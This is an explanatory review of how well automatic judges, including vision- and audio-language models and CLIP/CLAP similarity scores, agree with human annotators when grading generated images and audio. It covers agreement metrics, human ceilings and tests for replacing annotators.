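# How closely automatic judges agree with human annotators when grading generated images and audio

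## The graders: human annotators, model judges and similarity scores

People can grade the images and audio that generators produce from written prompts, but they are slow and cost money, so software now does most of the grading. Some of these automatic graders, or judges, are language models that take in the image or clip and answer questions about it. Others are formulas that measure how close an output is to its prompt in a space of learned vectors. A judge is only worth using if its grades resemble the ones people would have given, and how closely they do depends a good deal on how the judge arrives at them.

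Studies of judges use three answer formats: a closed question with a fixed set of answers, a numerical rating, and a choice between two outputs. For example, a generator given the prompt "A photo of three dogs" might return a sharp photo of two dogs. If the question is whether the picture shows three dogs, a human annotator answers no. When rating how well the picture fits the prompt on a scale from 1 to 5, the same annotator might give a 3 because it is a photo of dogs, or a 2 because the number of dogs seems to be the main point. If the other option is a blurry picture of three dogs, the annotator might choose either one, depending on whether the instructions put matching the prompt or visual quality first.

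A vision-language model (VLM), a language model that takes images as input and answers in text, can work in any of the three. A similarity score is a number such as 0.29 whatever the question was, and somebody has to decide how to interpret it.

The example also shows why researchers usually ask for two separate grades, one for text relevance (how well the output matches its prompt) and one for overall quality (how good it looks or sounds regardless of the prompt). The lawn picture falls short on text relevance, but its overall quality is fine.

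### People

Human grades come from crowd workers or from experts. Several people normally grade each item, and the researchers combine their answers into one reference label. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) used older collections of human grades in three formats. The annotators were grading captions written for images, not images made from captions, but the task is much the same. In one collection, experts rated each caption from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (free of errors). In another, at least three crowd workers voted yes or no on each caption, and the share of yes votes became the score. A third has 48 choices for every pair of captions, and the majority's pick counts as correct. A majority vote hides how close the vote was, so a pair that split 25 to 23 gets the same kind of label as one that split 48 to 0. A mean or a share of votes keeps that information.

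In *Cottage*, Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate the quality of 10,362 audio clips. Five workers rated each clip from 1 (completely unnatural) to 5 (a natural, high-quality recording), and their mean rating became the label. The workers were instructed to grade how a clip sounded, not what it depicted, so they never saw the prompt. A flawless recording of a cat would earn a 5 even if the prompt was for a dog.

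Lin and colleagues included one hidden clip of known quality in each batch of eleven, and rejected the batch if the worker's rating for that clip was off by two points or more. Workers who rate every clip near the middle of the scale would mostly pass this check, so the team also monitored the spread of each worker's ratings. They then compared these quality ratings with existing relevance ratings for the same clips. Relevance ratings clustered near the top of the scale while quality ratings centered on 3, so many clips matched their prompts but sounded mediocre.

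### Models that answer in text

In a typical VLM, an image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a small network converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then generates an answer one piece of text at a time. To use the VLM as a judge, a researcher supplies the image, the prompt it came from and a question. A short program then extracts the grade from the answer. The grade may be a yes or no, the letter of an option, a number, or the name of the better output.

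Audio-language models, which take sound as input, work the same way, and recent papers print their instructions in full. To grade relevance, *Cottage* instructs the model to reason step by step and then give a score between 1.00 and 5.00 inside a pair of tags, so that the program can find it. For paired choices, *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of speech judges, joins two clips with one second of silence and asks Google's Gemini to return the label "1", "2" or "tie". *AudioJudge* (2025) lists a further mode, in which the model compares a clip with a reference recording. Extracting the grade can fail because a model may produce text that contains no readable score. This happens often enough during reinforcement learning that *Cottage* rewarded its model for keeping to the format.

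A single question about a whole prompt leaves it unclear what went wrong. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, split the prompt into parts instead, an approach known as question decomposition. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. A language model (GPT-3) lists the elements of the prompt. For "A photo of three dogs" these are *photo*, *three* and *dogs*.
2. For each element it writes two questions, one whose right answer is yes ("are there three dogs?") and one with options ("how many dogs are there?", with choices from 1 to 4).
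3. Another model answers the questions from the prompt alone, without the image. Questions on which its answers do not match GPT-3's drop out.
4. A VLM answers the remaining questions from the image, and the score is the share it gets right.

If all six questions pass the filter, the picture of two dogs fails the two about number and scores 4/6, or 0.67. The method's appeal is that the failed questions show what is wrong with the image. It also weights all questions equally, so the same miscount lowers the score by a third here but by only a tenth for a longer prompt with twenty questions. A person might not discount the error in the same way.

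Decomposition works poorly when a prompt's meaning depends on how its parts relate to each other. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily". For this prompt, a later decomposition method produced questions such as "is the someone happy?", which does little to establish who is doing what.

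Their own method, VQAScore, keeps the prompt in one piece. It puts the text into a template (Does this figure show "a photo of three dogs"? Please answer yes or no.) and reads off the probability that the VLM assigns to the answer "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore}(\text{image}, \text{text}) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid \text{image}, \text{question}(\text{text}))$$

The score is continuous, so it can rank two pictures that would both get a printed "yes" but might score 0.97 and 0.61. However, the researcher needs access to the model's internal probabilities, which companies do not always provide.

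Lin and colleagues also built a model, CLIP-FlanT5, in which the question and the image can each affect how the other is processed. In many open VLMs, the image comes before the question and the language model works strictly from left to right, so the question can't affect how the model processes the image.

### Similarity scores

Before VLMs were good enough for this work, CLIPScore was the usual automatic grade for a generated image. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. Hessel and colleagues proposed the score for grading captions, but it works the same way whether a machine produced the caption or the image, so developers of image generators adopted it. According to Lin and colleagues, developers of recent text-to-image systems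 still mostly reported CLIPScore in 2024.

CLAP is the counterpart for sound. In *CLAP*, Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues (2022) trained the original model at Microsoft on 128,010 pairs of audio clips and descriptions. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) then collected 633,526 pairs for a version known as LAION-CLAP, described in *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation*. LAION-CLAP uses an audio encoder to process a spectrogram (a chart of a sound's frequencies over time) and a text encoder to process the caption. Each encoder outputs a list of 512 numbers.

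Training pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes the rest apart. Each step takes a batch of N clips with their N captions and computes the similarity of every clip to every caption. That gives N matching pairs and N² − N mismatches, so the largest batches that Wu and colleagues used, with 4,608 pairs, contain about 21 million mismatches. Writing *a* for the embedding of a clip, *t* for that of a caption and *s* for their similarity, the loss that training reduces is

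$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(a_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(a_i,t_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s(a_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(a_j,t_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the share of similarity that clip *i* gives to its own caption among all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the same thing seen from the caption's side. The temperature τ is a small number, learned in training, that magnifies differences. The similarity itself is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, and after training this cosine is the CLAPScore:

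$$s(a,t) = \frac{a \cdot t}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

For example, a clip of a dog barking in the rain might have the embedding (2, 1, 2), the caption "a dog barks in the rain" (2, 2, 1), and the caption "someone plays the piano" (−1, 2, 2). Each embedding has length 3, because its squares add up to 9. The clip's cosine similarity is (4 + 2 + 2)/9 = 0.89 with the dog caption and (−2 + 2 + 4)/9 = 0.44 with the piano caption. With only these two captions in the batch and τ at 0.1, the dog caption's share of the total is almost 99%, and the clip adds about 0.01 to the sum inside the loss. If the two similarities were swapped, the clip would add about 4.5, and training would adjust both encoders to reduce it.

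The second embedding can also come from a recording instead of a text. If a real recording of a dog in the rain has the embedding (2, −1, 2), the generated clip scores (4 − 1 + 4)/9 = 0.78 against it. Papers call both numbers CLAPScore, although the text version compares a sound with a description and the reference version compares two sounds. The reference version avoids the text encoder and its weaknesses, but somebody has to choose the recordings, and a good clip that sounds unlike them gets a lower score. *MMMG* (2025), a benchmark for generators, reports the two separately.

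A similarity score such as 0.89 does not by itself show whether an output is good. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine between an image and a caption, and their values generally ran from about 0 to about 0.4, so they defined CLIPScore as 2.5 times the cosine, with negative values set to zero. This rescaling makes scores easier to read but does not establish a passing score. That hardly matters when comparing two outputs, since the one with the higher score wins. A yes-or-no verdict needs a threshold, and *SpaceVLM* (2025) explains that a single threshold can work only if the embeddings that belong to a concept form a tight cluster, well apart from everything else.

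A raw cosine similarity is easier to interpret on a scale set by known cases. Kuan and Lee (2026), in *The Sound of Absence*, built such a scale for pairs of texts in LAION-CLAP, with 0 as the similarity to an unrelated text and 1 as the similarity to a paraphrase. A description "with Y", where Y is some sound, scored 1.07 against the same description "with no Y", so denying a sound moved the embedding no further than rewording the sentence did.

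### What one embedding loses

A text embedding from CLIP or CLAP records, roughly, which things a prompt mentions but not what it says about them. If two prompts have the same embedding, any image or audio clip gets the same similarity score for both.

Order is the clearest case. *CompA* (Ghosh, Seth and colleagues, 2023) shuffled the words of the captions in two standard tests of whether CLAP can find the right clip for a caption. The share of cases in which CLAP ranked the right clip first fell by only 0.04 on average. The paper also paired clips that had the same two sounds in a different order, with matching captions, and the models it tested did little better than guessing. Music seems no different, since four models of this type in *Don't CLAP* (2026) performed at chance when ranking captions with swapped details.

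Ghosh and colleagues point to the training data as a reason models ignore the order of sounds. Most clips in the usual collections contain a single sound event, so a model can match clips to captions well without using order, and the loss does not penalize it for ignoring order.

Similarity models handle negation worse. Kuan and Lee gave eight audio-text models four descriptions of a clip, with the correct one stating that a sound was absent. The models picked it 0.2% to 1.1% of the time on one dataset and 1.9% to 7.1% on another, compared with 25% for random guessing. Scores that far below chance mean that naming a sound pulls the text embedding toward that sound even when the sentence says it is absent. For images, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that CLIP gets a negated object right on just those images where it fails to recognize the object.

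Ordinary captions teach little about number beyond small counts. According to the same paper, people who describe pictures tend to write "several" or "a group of" once there are more than a few things to count. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) had to add the skill by training on captions with the wrong number put in.

Better training may not fully solve the problem. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, prove that if a space of this kind represents basic image content properly, it cannot also handle spatial relations, negation or attributes tied to particular objects. An early step in the proof shows that the embedding of a picture with two objects must be the sum of the two objects' embeddings, rescaled to length one. If colors add in the same way, the sum doesn't preserve which color belongs to which object, so a red cube with a blue ball has the same embedding as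 a blue cube with a red ball.

The proof depends on its definition of proper behavior, part of which looks too demanding. For negation, the definition requires "no dog" to lie further from "dog" than from any other text, and it is not obvious that a sensible scale would do this. The point about sums does not depend on that requirement. The proposed remedy keeps the whole table of similarities between words and image patches and uses a small network to turn it into a score.

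The design of the encoders also limits what similarity scores can measure. *Text-Prompted CLAP* (2026) points out that CLAP encodes the clip and the text independently, so a clip's embedding is the same whether the prompt is about the order of two sounds or their loudness. The comparison can't use any information that the audio encoder left out.

### Audio-language models as judges

A newer way to grade audio, already used for images, is to question a model that processes the clip and the prompt together. An audio-language model usually consists of an audio encoder attached to a large language model. In *AQAScore*, Kuan, Chang and Lee (2026) adapt VQAScore to audio. They ask the model whether the audio contains the sound events described in the text, then divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives 0.6 to "Yes", 0.2 to "No" and the rest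 to other words, the score is 0.75.

Kuan and colleagues could not obtain these probabilities from the commercial models they tried, GPT-4-Audio and Gemini 2.5, so they had to ask those models for a written rating instead. They also tested a two-stage method, in which a model describes the clip in words and then compares its description with the prompt. The comparison can only use what the description mentions.

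Lin and colleagues built Cottage by training an open audio-language model, Qwen2.5-Omni, to write out its reasons before giving a score. In one of their examples, the prompt is "A loud motor begins to pick up speed then cuts out and slowly stops," but the clip is a steady drone throughout, and the human ratings average 2.10 out of 5. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Omni described a motor that starts loudly, slows down and stops, and gave the clip 4.50. Cottage wrote that the pitch never changes and gave it 1.80.

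Cottage's developers chose the example, so it is little evidence of how often either thing happens. But the mistake is instructive, because the untrained model had paraphrased the prompt and graded the paraphrase. *Don't CLAP* reports a similar problem. The audio-language model it tested, Qwen2-Audio, beat the CLAP-type models mainly because of what it had learned about text rather than because of the music. A CLAPScore cannot go wrong in quite this way, because its audio encoder never receives the prompt.

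## How agreement is measured and what limits it

Researchers test a judge by having it grade outputs that people have already graded, then comparing the two sets of grades. Several metrics can summarize the comparison as one number, and the same grades can score very well on one metric and very poorly on another. Agreement among the annotators also matters, because no judge can reliably match labels that would change with different annotators.

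### Yes-or-no answers

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two graders give the same answer. For *n* items with answers *a* and *b*,

$$p_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[a_i = b_i]$$

The agreement rate is easy to interpret, but it is inflated when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose generators almost always fail a task. Out of 80 images, the human label is "yes" for two, and the judge says "yes" to two different ones. The judge and the human agree on the 76 images they both rejected, so the agreement rate is 95%, even though the judge missed both successes and wrongly accepted two failures. A judge that said "no" every time would score 97.5%.

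Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by guessing at their usual rates:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_{c} p_a(c)\,p_b(c)$$

Here *p_a(c)* is how often the first grader gives answer *c*. Each grader says "no" 97.5% of the time, so guessing at those rates would produce agreement of 0.975² + 0.025² = 0.951. Kappa is therefore (0.950 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), which is −0.026 when calculated from unrounded values. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so this judge did slightly worse than guessing.

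These totals reproduce the 95.0% agreement and Pearson correlation of −0.026 that *MMMG* reports for the open VLM Qwen2.5-VL on the Math task. (For yes-or-no answers, Pearson and kappa are equal when both graders answer "yes" equally often.) The counts are reconstructed because the paper doesn't report them, but GPT-4o's figures on the same task fit one human "yes" better than two.

The sample has too few successes to show whether the judge can recognize one. The judge's kappa was −0.026, but it would have been 0.49 if one of its two "yes" answers had been given to a real success.

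Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators, and it tolerates missing grades:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D_o* is the average disagreement between two grades of the same item, and *D_e* is the average disagreement between two grades drawn at random from the whole dataset. For yes-or-no answers, each mismatch counts as 1. For ratings, it can count as the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. The 80 images have an alpha of −0.02.

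Not every chance correction would reveal the problem. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that Randolph's kappa assumes all answers are equally likely, which puts chance agreement at 50% for a yes-or-no question. By that measure, the same 80 images score 0.90. Elangovan and colleagues think this version suits a contest that one side wins almost every time, where the rare answers hardly matter, but in the example the rare answers are what matters most.

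### Ratings, rankings and ties

For numerical grades, the usual measure is the Pearson correlation. With human scores *x* and judge scores *y*,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how close the points lie to a straight line when one grader's scores are plotted against the other's. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures only how closely the two graders agree on the order of the items.

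Neither measure accounts for whether a judge scores too high or too low overall. A judge that rates every image exactly one point too high has a correlation of 1. Elangovan and colleagues found a related problem in ratings of how coherent written summaries were. Mistral Large 2, a language model from 2024, had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 with the median human rating, but it gave almost no summary a 5, though the median human rating was 5 for more than 24% of them. That judge might be adequate for picking the better of two summaries, but it would badly undercount the excellent ones.

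Kendall's tau works on pairs of items. Let *C* be the number of pairs that the human scores and the judge's scores put in the same order, and *D* the number they put in opposite orders. The remaining pairs are tied in the human scores only (*T_h*), in the judge's scores only (*T_m*), or in both (*T_hm*). The most common version of tau, and the pairwise accuracy that Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, propose instead, are

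$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}, \qquad \text{acc} = \frac{C+T_{hm}}{C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm}}$$

A small example from their paper shows how tau and pairwise accuracy differ. Suppose people score six outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One judge gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, which gets 14 of the 15 pairs right and swaps only the last two outputs. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which gets only 9 pairs right because it ranks four outputs that people considered equal. Tau is nearly the same for both judges, at 0.78 and 0.77, while pairwise accuracy is 0.93 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

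Ties are common. In the machine translation data that Deutsch and colleagues used, human scores were tied for 53% of pairs of English–German translations. A judge built on GPT-4 tied 70% of the pairs, and COMET-22, a trained formula with continuous output, tied 1.3%. Similarly, a VLM that rates images from 1 to 5 produces many ties, while a similarity score almost never gives two images the same number. To compare such judges fairly, Deutsch and colleagues count two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, and choose the threshold that gives each judge its best accuracy. The threshold did not always carry over from one year's data to the next, so it has to be chosen again for each dataset.

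The GPT-4 judge's rank among 18 metrics depended heavily on how agreement was measured. It came first by tau-b, fifteenth by a version of tau that counts a judge's ties as errors, and sixth by pairwise accuracy with the thresholds. Pairwise accuracy also needs a baseline, since a dummy metric that labeled every pair a tie scored 53.4% and the best real metric scored 60.5%.

Papers also don't always specify whether they correlate all the scores at once or compute a correlation for each prompt and average the results. Pooling all the scores can overstate a judge's agreement with humans. If generators do well on "a dog" and badly on "seven spoons", a judge that scores only the apparent difficulty of the prompt will correlate with the human scores even though it ignores the images. Within one prompt, its scores can't track the human scores because it gives every image the same score.

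Averaging correlations over prompts can also inflate measured agreement. When a judge gives every output for a prompt the same score, the correlation is undefined, and the prompt usually drops out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues deliberately produced this effect by rounding one metric's scores into a few coarse buckets. Many of the difficult cases dropped out, and the average correlation rose by a large margin even though the metric had not improved. Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem because it is always defined.

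Win rates, which studies use to compare generators, are not a measure of agreement at all. In *DRAMA-Eval*, a benchmark for acted speech, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compute them as

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

Two graders can produce the same win rate but disagree on most individual pairs. Elangovan and colleagues describe an example with 38 pairs of chatbot answers. The win rate based on Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments was within 8 points of the human one, while the rate based on GPT-4's was 21 points off. Yet GPT-4 matched the human majority on 61% of the pairs and Sonnet on 50%.

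### What a person would score

An 85% agreement rate between an automatic judge and human annotators could be poor or excellent, depending on how often another person would agree with those annotators. This human agreement rate is called the human ceiling, and papers compute it in ways that aren't equivalent.

Suppose three annotators each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Any two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. The majority vote is right when at least two annotators are right, which happens 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2% of the time. A judge that is right 95% of the time then matches the majority on 0.95 × 0.972 + 0.05 × 0.028 = 92.5% of items. The table repeats the calculation for other graders.

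| How often the grader is right | Agreement with the majority of three | Agreement with a single annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| 90% (another person) | 87.8% | 82.0% |
| 95% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| 100% | 97.2% | 90.0% |

Many papers report the judge's agreement with the majority vote (middle column) next to the agreement between pairs of annotators (right-hand column). Beating inter-annotator agreement this way proves very little, because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's answer. For example, a judge that is right 85% of the time, less often than any of the annotators, would still appear better than them. It would agree with the majority 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators would agree with each other 82% of the time.

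A leave-one-out ceiling avoids the problem. The researcher sets one annotator aside, scores both that person and the judge against the remaining annotators, and repeats this for each annotator. In the example, the 85% judge then scores 78%, compared with 82% for the held-out annotators. Hiring a fourth annotator and scoring that person against the majority works equally well. Scoring the original annotators against a majority that includes their own votes inflates their scores, because each person's vote makes the label more likely to match their own answer. In the example they would get 91.0%, about three points more than a fourth annotator of the same skill.

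All of this assumes that annotators make errors independently. If some images mislead every annotator in the same way, the annotators agree on wrong answers. This raises the ceiling on agreement, and a judge that grades those images correctly gets a lower agreement score.

For ratings, there is a standard correction for noisy labels, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the labels' reliability:

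$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R}}, \qquad R = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

Here *R* is the reliability of the mean rating from *k* annotators, and *r̄* is the average correlation between pairs of annotators. Suppose three people rate each clip, *r̄* is 0.40, and a judge's ratings correlate at 0.50 with the annotators' mean. The reliability is 1.2/1.8 = 0.67, and dividing 0.50 by its square root, 0.82, gives a corrected correlation of 0.61. A fourth annotator would be expected to correlate at 0.52 with the same mean, or 0.63 after correction. The judge is therefore slightly worse than a fourth annotator, even though its 0.50 is higher than the 0.40 correlation between annotators.

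The correction estimates how well the judge would correlate with the average rating from a very large crowd, but it doesn't make any individual label more accurate. It treats every difference between annotators as noise, which is doubtful when they have different tastes. When labels are unreliable, it can also produce impossible values. If the reliability were 0.20, the same judge would get a corrected correlation of 1.12, but a correlation can't exceed 1.

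Sample size limits the precision of these figures. An agreement rate of 92.5% on 80 items (74 matches) has a standard error of √(0.925 × 0.075/80), or about 2.9 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 6 points either way. Reducing that margin to 1 point would take around 2,500 items. Correlations are even less precise, and a value of 0.50 from 80 items is compatible with true values from about 0.32 to 0.65. These margins assume the items are unrelated, so 80 images made from only ten prompts would give less precise estimates.

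### Items on which people disagree

Elangovan and colleagues argue that one overall figure can hide where a judge fails, and that it does so most when people disagree a lot. Their main evidence comes from MNLI, a text dataset in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another. They used Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge and sorted the items by how strongly the people agreed:

| MNLI items | Alpha among people | Alpha between the judge and the human majority |
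|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Weakest majorities (16% of items) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge does much worse than a person on clear items, but it seems as good as a person overall because it does comparatively well on items where the people were close to guessing. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated judge that answered at random. If two people disagree about an item, a random third answer can't lower the agreement, so a dataset full of such items makes almost any judge seem as good as a person.

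This argument is only partly convincing, because the first column results from how the items were sorted. People score 1.00 on the unanimous items because those items were selected for that agreement. A sixth annotator who had no part in the selection would also have scored below 1.00 on them, and would probably have scored above 0.04 on the contested items. The crossing of the two columns therefore doesn't show that the judge is worse than a person.

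The sorting does provide a nearly clean test of a judge. In the earlier example, the three annotators are unanimous on 73% of items, and their shared answer is right 99.9% of the time, so a judge that contradicts them is most likely wrong. Sonnet contradicted unanimous annotators on 11% of such items in MNLI and 20% in SNLI, a similar dataset. These error rates are more informative than the overall alpha of 0.72, though unanimous items are probably easier than average.

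Elangovan and colleagues' second point holds up better. Chance corrections account for people who guess when they are unsure, and whose guesses vary from one attempt to the next, but models tend to repeat their mistakes. Sonnet answered each MNLI item 20 times, at a setting that encourages variation, and agreed with itself at an alpha of 0.96. That figure would suggest a well-defined task if it came from a group of people, but for a model it mostly means that asking again won't correct its mistakes.

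For matters of taste, where no single label is right, one proposal is to compare whole distributions of ratings. For all items with a median human rating of, say, 4, the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the distribution of the judge's ratings is from that of the human ratings, with 0 meaning they are identical. This would reveal a judge that never gives a 5, but it can miss one that gives the right mix of ratings to the wrong items, so the recommendation is to report it alongside the sorted correlations.

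### When a judge may replace an annotator

None of these measures includes a threshold for how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the leave-one-out idea into a rule with a yes-or-no result. The rule needs at least three annotators and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 items.

The test sets aside annotator *j* and checks, item by item, whether the judge or annotator *j* is closer to the remaining annotators. For categories, closer means agreeing with more of them, and for ratings it means a smaller squared error. Let ρ_judge be the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the annotator, and ρ_j the share on which the annotator is at least as close as the judge. The judge beats annotator *j* if a significance test supports

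$$\rho_{\text{judge}} > \rho_j - \varepsilon$$

The researcher repeats this for every annotator and corrects for running several tests. If the judge beats at least half of the annotators, it may replace a human annotator. The margin ε allows for the higher cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

The study tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. In one dataset, six trained annotators had rated photographs of skin lesions for features such as color and asymmetry. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a Pearson correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings and beat all six annotators, while GPT-4o had 0.67 and beat none. Models with similar correlations can therefore get very different results on the test. The models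 did well on color but struggled with shape, so passing on the whole dataset would not mean that a model did well on every question in it.

Because of the margin, a judge can pass the test while being considerably less accurate than the human annotators. If the three annotators from before are each right 90% of the time, and the judge's errors are independent of theirs, the gap between the two shares is 0.8 times the difference in accuracy. With the crowd-worker margin of 0.1, a judge that is right only 78% of the time will pass if there are enough items. With the expert margin of 0.2, 66% is enough. Accepting a less accurate judge may be reasonable when labels are expensive.

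Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test's scoring predicts the majority vote for categories and the mean for ratings. A judge that reproduced the full range of human opinion would score worse than one that always gave the consensus answer. This scoring suits a benchmark that needs one label per image, but not a study of how tastes differ.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) instead replaces one annotator with the model and tests whether agreement within the group rises or falls by no more than a set margin. A model that raised agreement beyond that margin would fail, even if it did so by making fewer mistakes than the person it replaced.

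Both tests require the same people to grade every item, which crowdsourced data rarely offers. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement in a follow-up to the alternative annotator test. Their procedure draws items at random, picks three human grades for each and replaces one of the three with the judge's. It then compares alpha for the mixed panel with alpha for the human one, and repeats the whole draw many times. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the draws,

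$$\alpha_{\text{mixed}} > \alpha_{\text{human}} - 0.1\,(1-\alpha_{\text{human}})$$

The judge may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. For the three annotators in the example, assuming equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items, this raises the required accuracy to about 87%. CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with known contents, made it possible to compare the test's results with the judges' true accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

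Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with the best prompt for each judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

When human annotators barely agree with each other, it means little that an automatic judge passes a test against them. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), three people labeled 58 items from inside a language model, with an average kappa of 0.29 between them. The model used as a labeler averaged 0.44 with the same people and beat all three in the alternative annotator test. Its labels were the better choice, but with kappas this low, neither set seems very reliable. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a judge answering at random can start to pass their own test once alpha among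 the human annotators drops below 0.1, and they advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2.

Human agreement on generated images and audio often falls below that threshold. Human alpha was 0.12 on both image preference datasets, 0.04 for preferences between generated videos, and 0.01 and 0.05 on two sets of synthetic speech. Such data can still yield good labels if enough people grade each item. If we treat 0.12 as the correlation between two annotators, the reliability formula gives a reliability of 0.29 for the average of three people's grades and 0.73 for the average of twenty.

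## Yes-or-no and multiple-choice checks of images

People rarely disagree about whether a picture contains three dogs, though they often disagree about which of two pictures is better. Studies that ask closed questions about images therefore report the highest agreement, both between annotators and between annotators and judges. The better vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 usually agree with human labels 91% to 98% of the time. How much these figures mean depends on which questions the researchers asked and which they left out.

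### The questions in MMMG

MMMG, the benchmark behind the Math example above, tests generators of images, of audio, and of both mixed with text. Its first version, from May 2025, had 49 tasks and 937 instructions. The figures here come from the revised version, which has 55 tasks and 1,288 instructions. Fifteen of the tasks ask for an image alone and 22 for images combined with text. A program can check some of the outputs, for instance by measuring the color of a region that the generator had to fill. Most of the others need a model as judge, and for those the developers compared the model's grades with human grades.

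The comparison covered 978 instructions. For each one, the developers took one output from each of two randomly chosen generators. Two annotators from a pool of 20 graduate students graded each output independently, and a third settled any disagreement. They gave 5,192 answers to 2,596 questions, some of which were about audio.

The developers wrote two kinds of rules for the judge. A format rubric specifies how it must answer, and a content rubric specifies what it must look for. In the counting task, the format rubric turns an open question into a multiple-choice one. The judge is asked how many objects of a given kind are in the image and must reply with a single letter. The choices are fewer than 3, exactly 3, 4, 5 or 6, and more than 6. Because of the last option, the judge doesn't need an exact count of a crowded picture, so if it counts eight spoons when there are nine, it still picks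 the right letter.

For yes-or-no questions, the judge has to reason step by step before answering, which the developers found much more reliable than an immediate yes or no.

Content rubrics describe the likely failure as well as the correct result. For a prompt about a cube-shaped basketball, the judge checks for a basketball shaped like a cube "instead of a sphere", which makes it less likely to accept an ordinary ball. Questions about left and right refer to the flat layout of the picture, because perspective tended to confuse the models. These questions also include an option for objects that are not clearly on either side.

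The annotators answered reworded versions of the same image questions, with extra criteria to reduce ambiguity. The agreement rate therefore measures how well the judge's answers match people's when both check for the same thing. It can't show whether the questions were well chosen. If a question omits part of the prompt, neither the annotators nor the judge will check that part, and agreement will stay high.

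### How three judges compared

The developers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the largest version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows each model's agreement with the final human label on selected tasks, next to the agreement between the first two annotators. For the task with two texts, the figures are word accuracy, which measures how closely two transcriptions match.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Two annotators |
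|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 87.5% | 96.3% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| Absolute position (such as top left) | 82.5% | 92.5% | 83.9% | 98.3% |
| Position relative to another object | 92.5% | 82.5% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| Two texts in one image | 84.1% | 64.6% | 57.4% | 93.8% |
| Replacing an object | 92.5% | 97.5% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| Altering an object | 97.5% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 92.5% |
| Average of all 30 tasks | 93.5% | 91.3% | 86.7% | 98.0% |
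| Average Pearson correlation | 0.865 | 0.846 | 0.718 | 0.950 |

GPT-4o came closest to the annotators on average, but its answers still differed from the final label on 6.5% of items, roughly six times the estimated rate for another annotator. That estimate assumes annotators make errors independently. If so, a 98% agreement rate between two of them means that each is right about 99% of the time and differs from the final label on about 1% of items.

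GPT-4o's weakest task was absolute position, where it disagreed with the annotators on more than one image in six. Gemini 2.5 did 10 points better on that task and almost 9 points better on counting. However, it did 10 points worse than GPT-4o on relative position and was also much worse at reading two texts in the same image.

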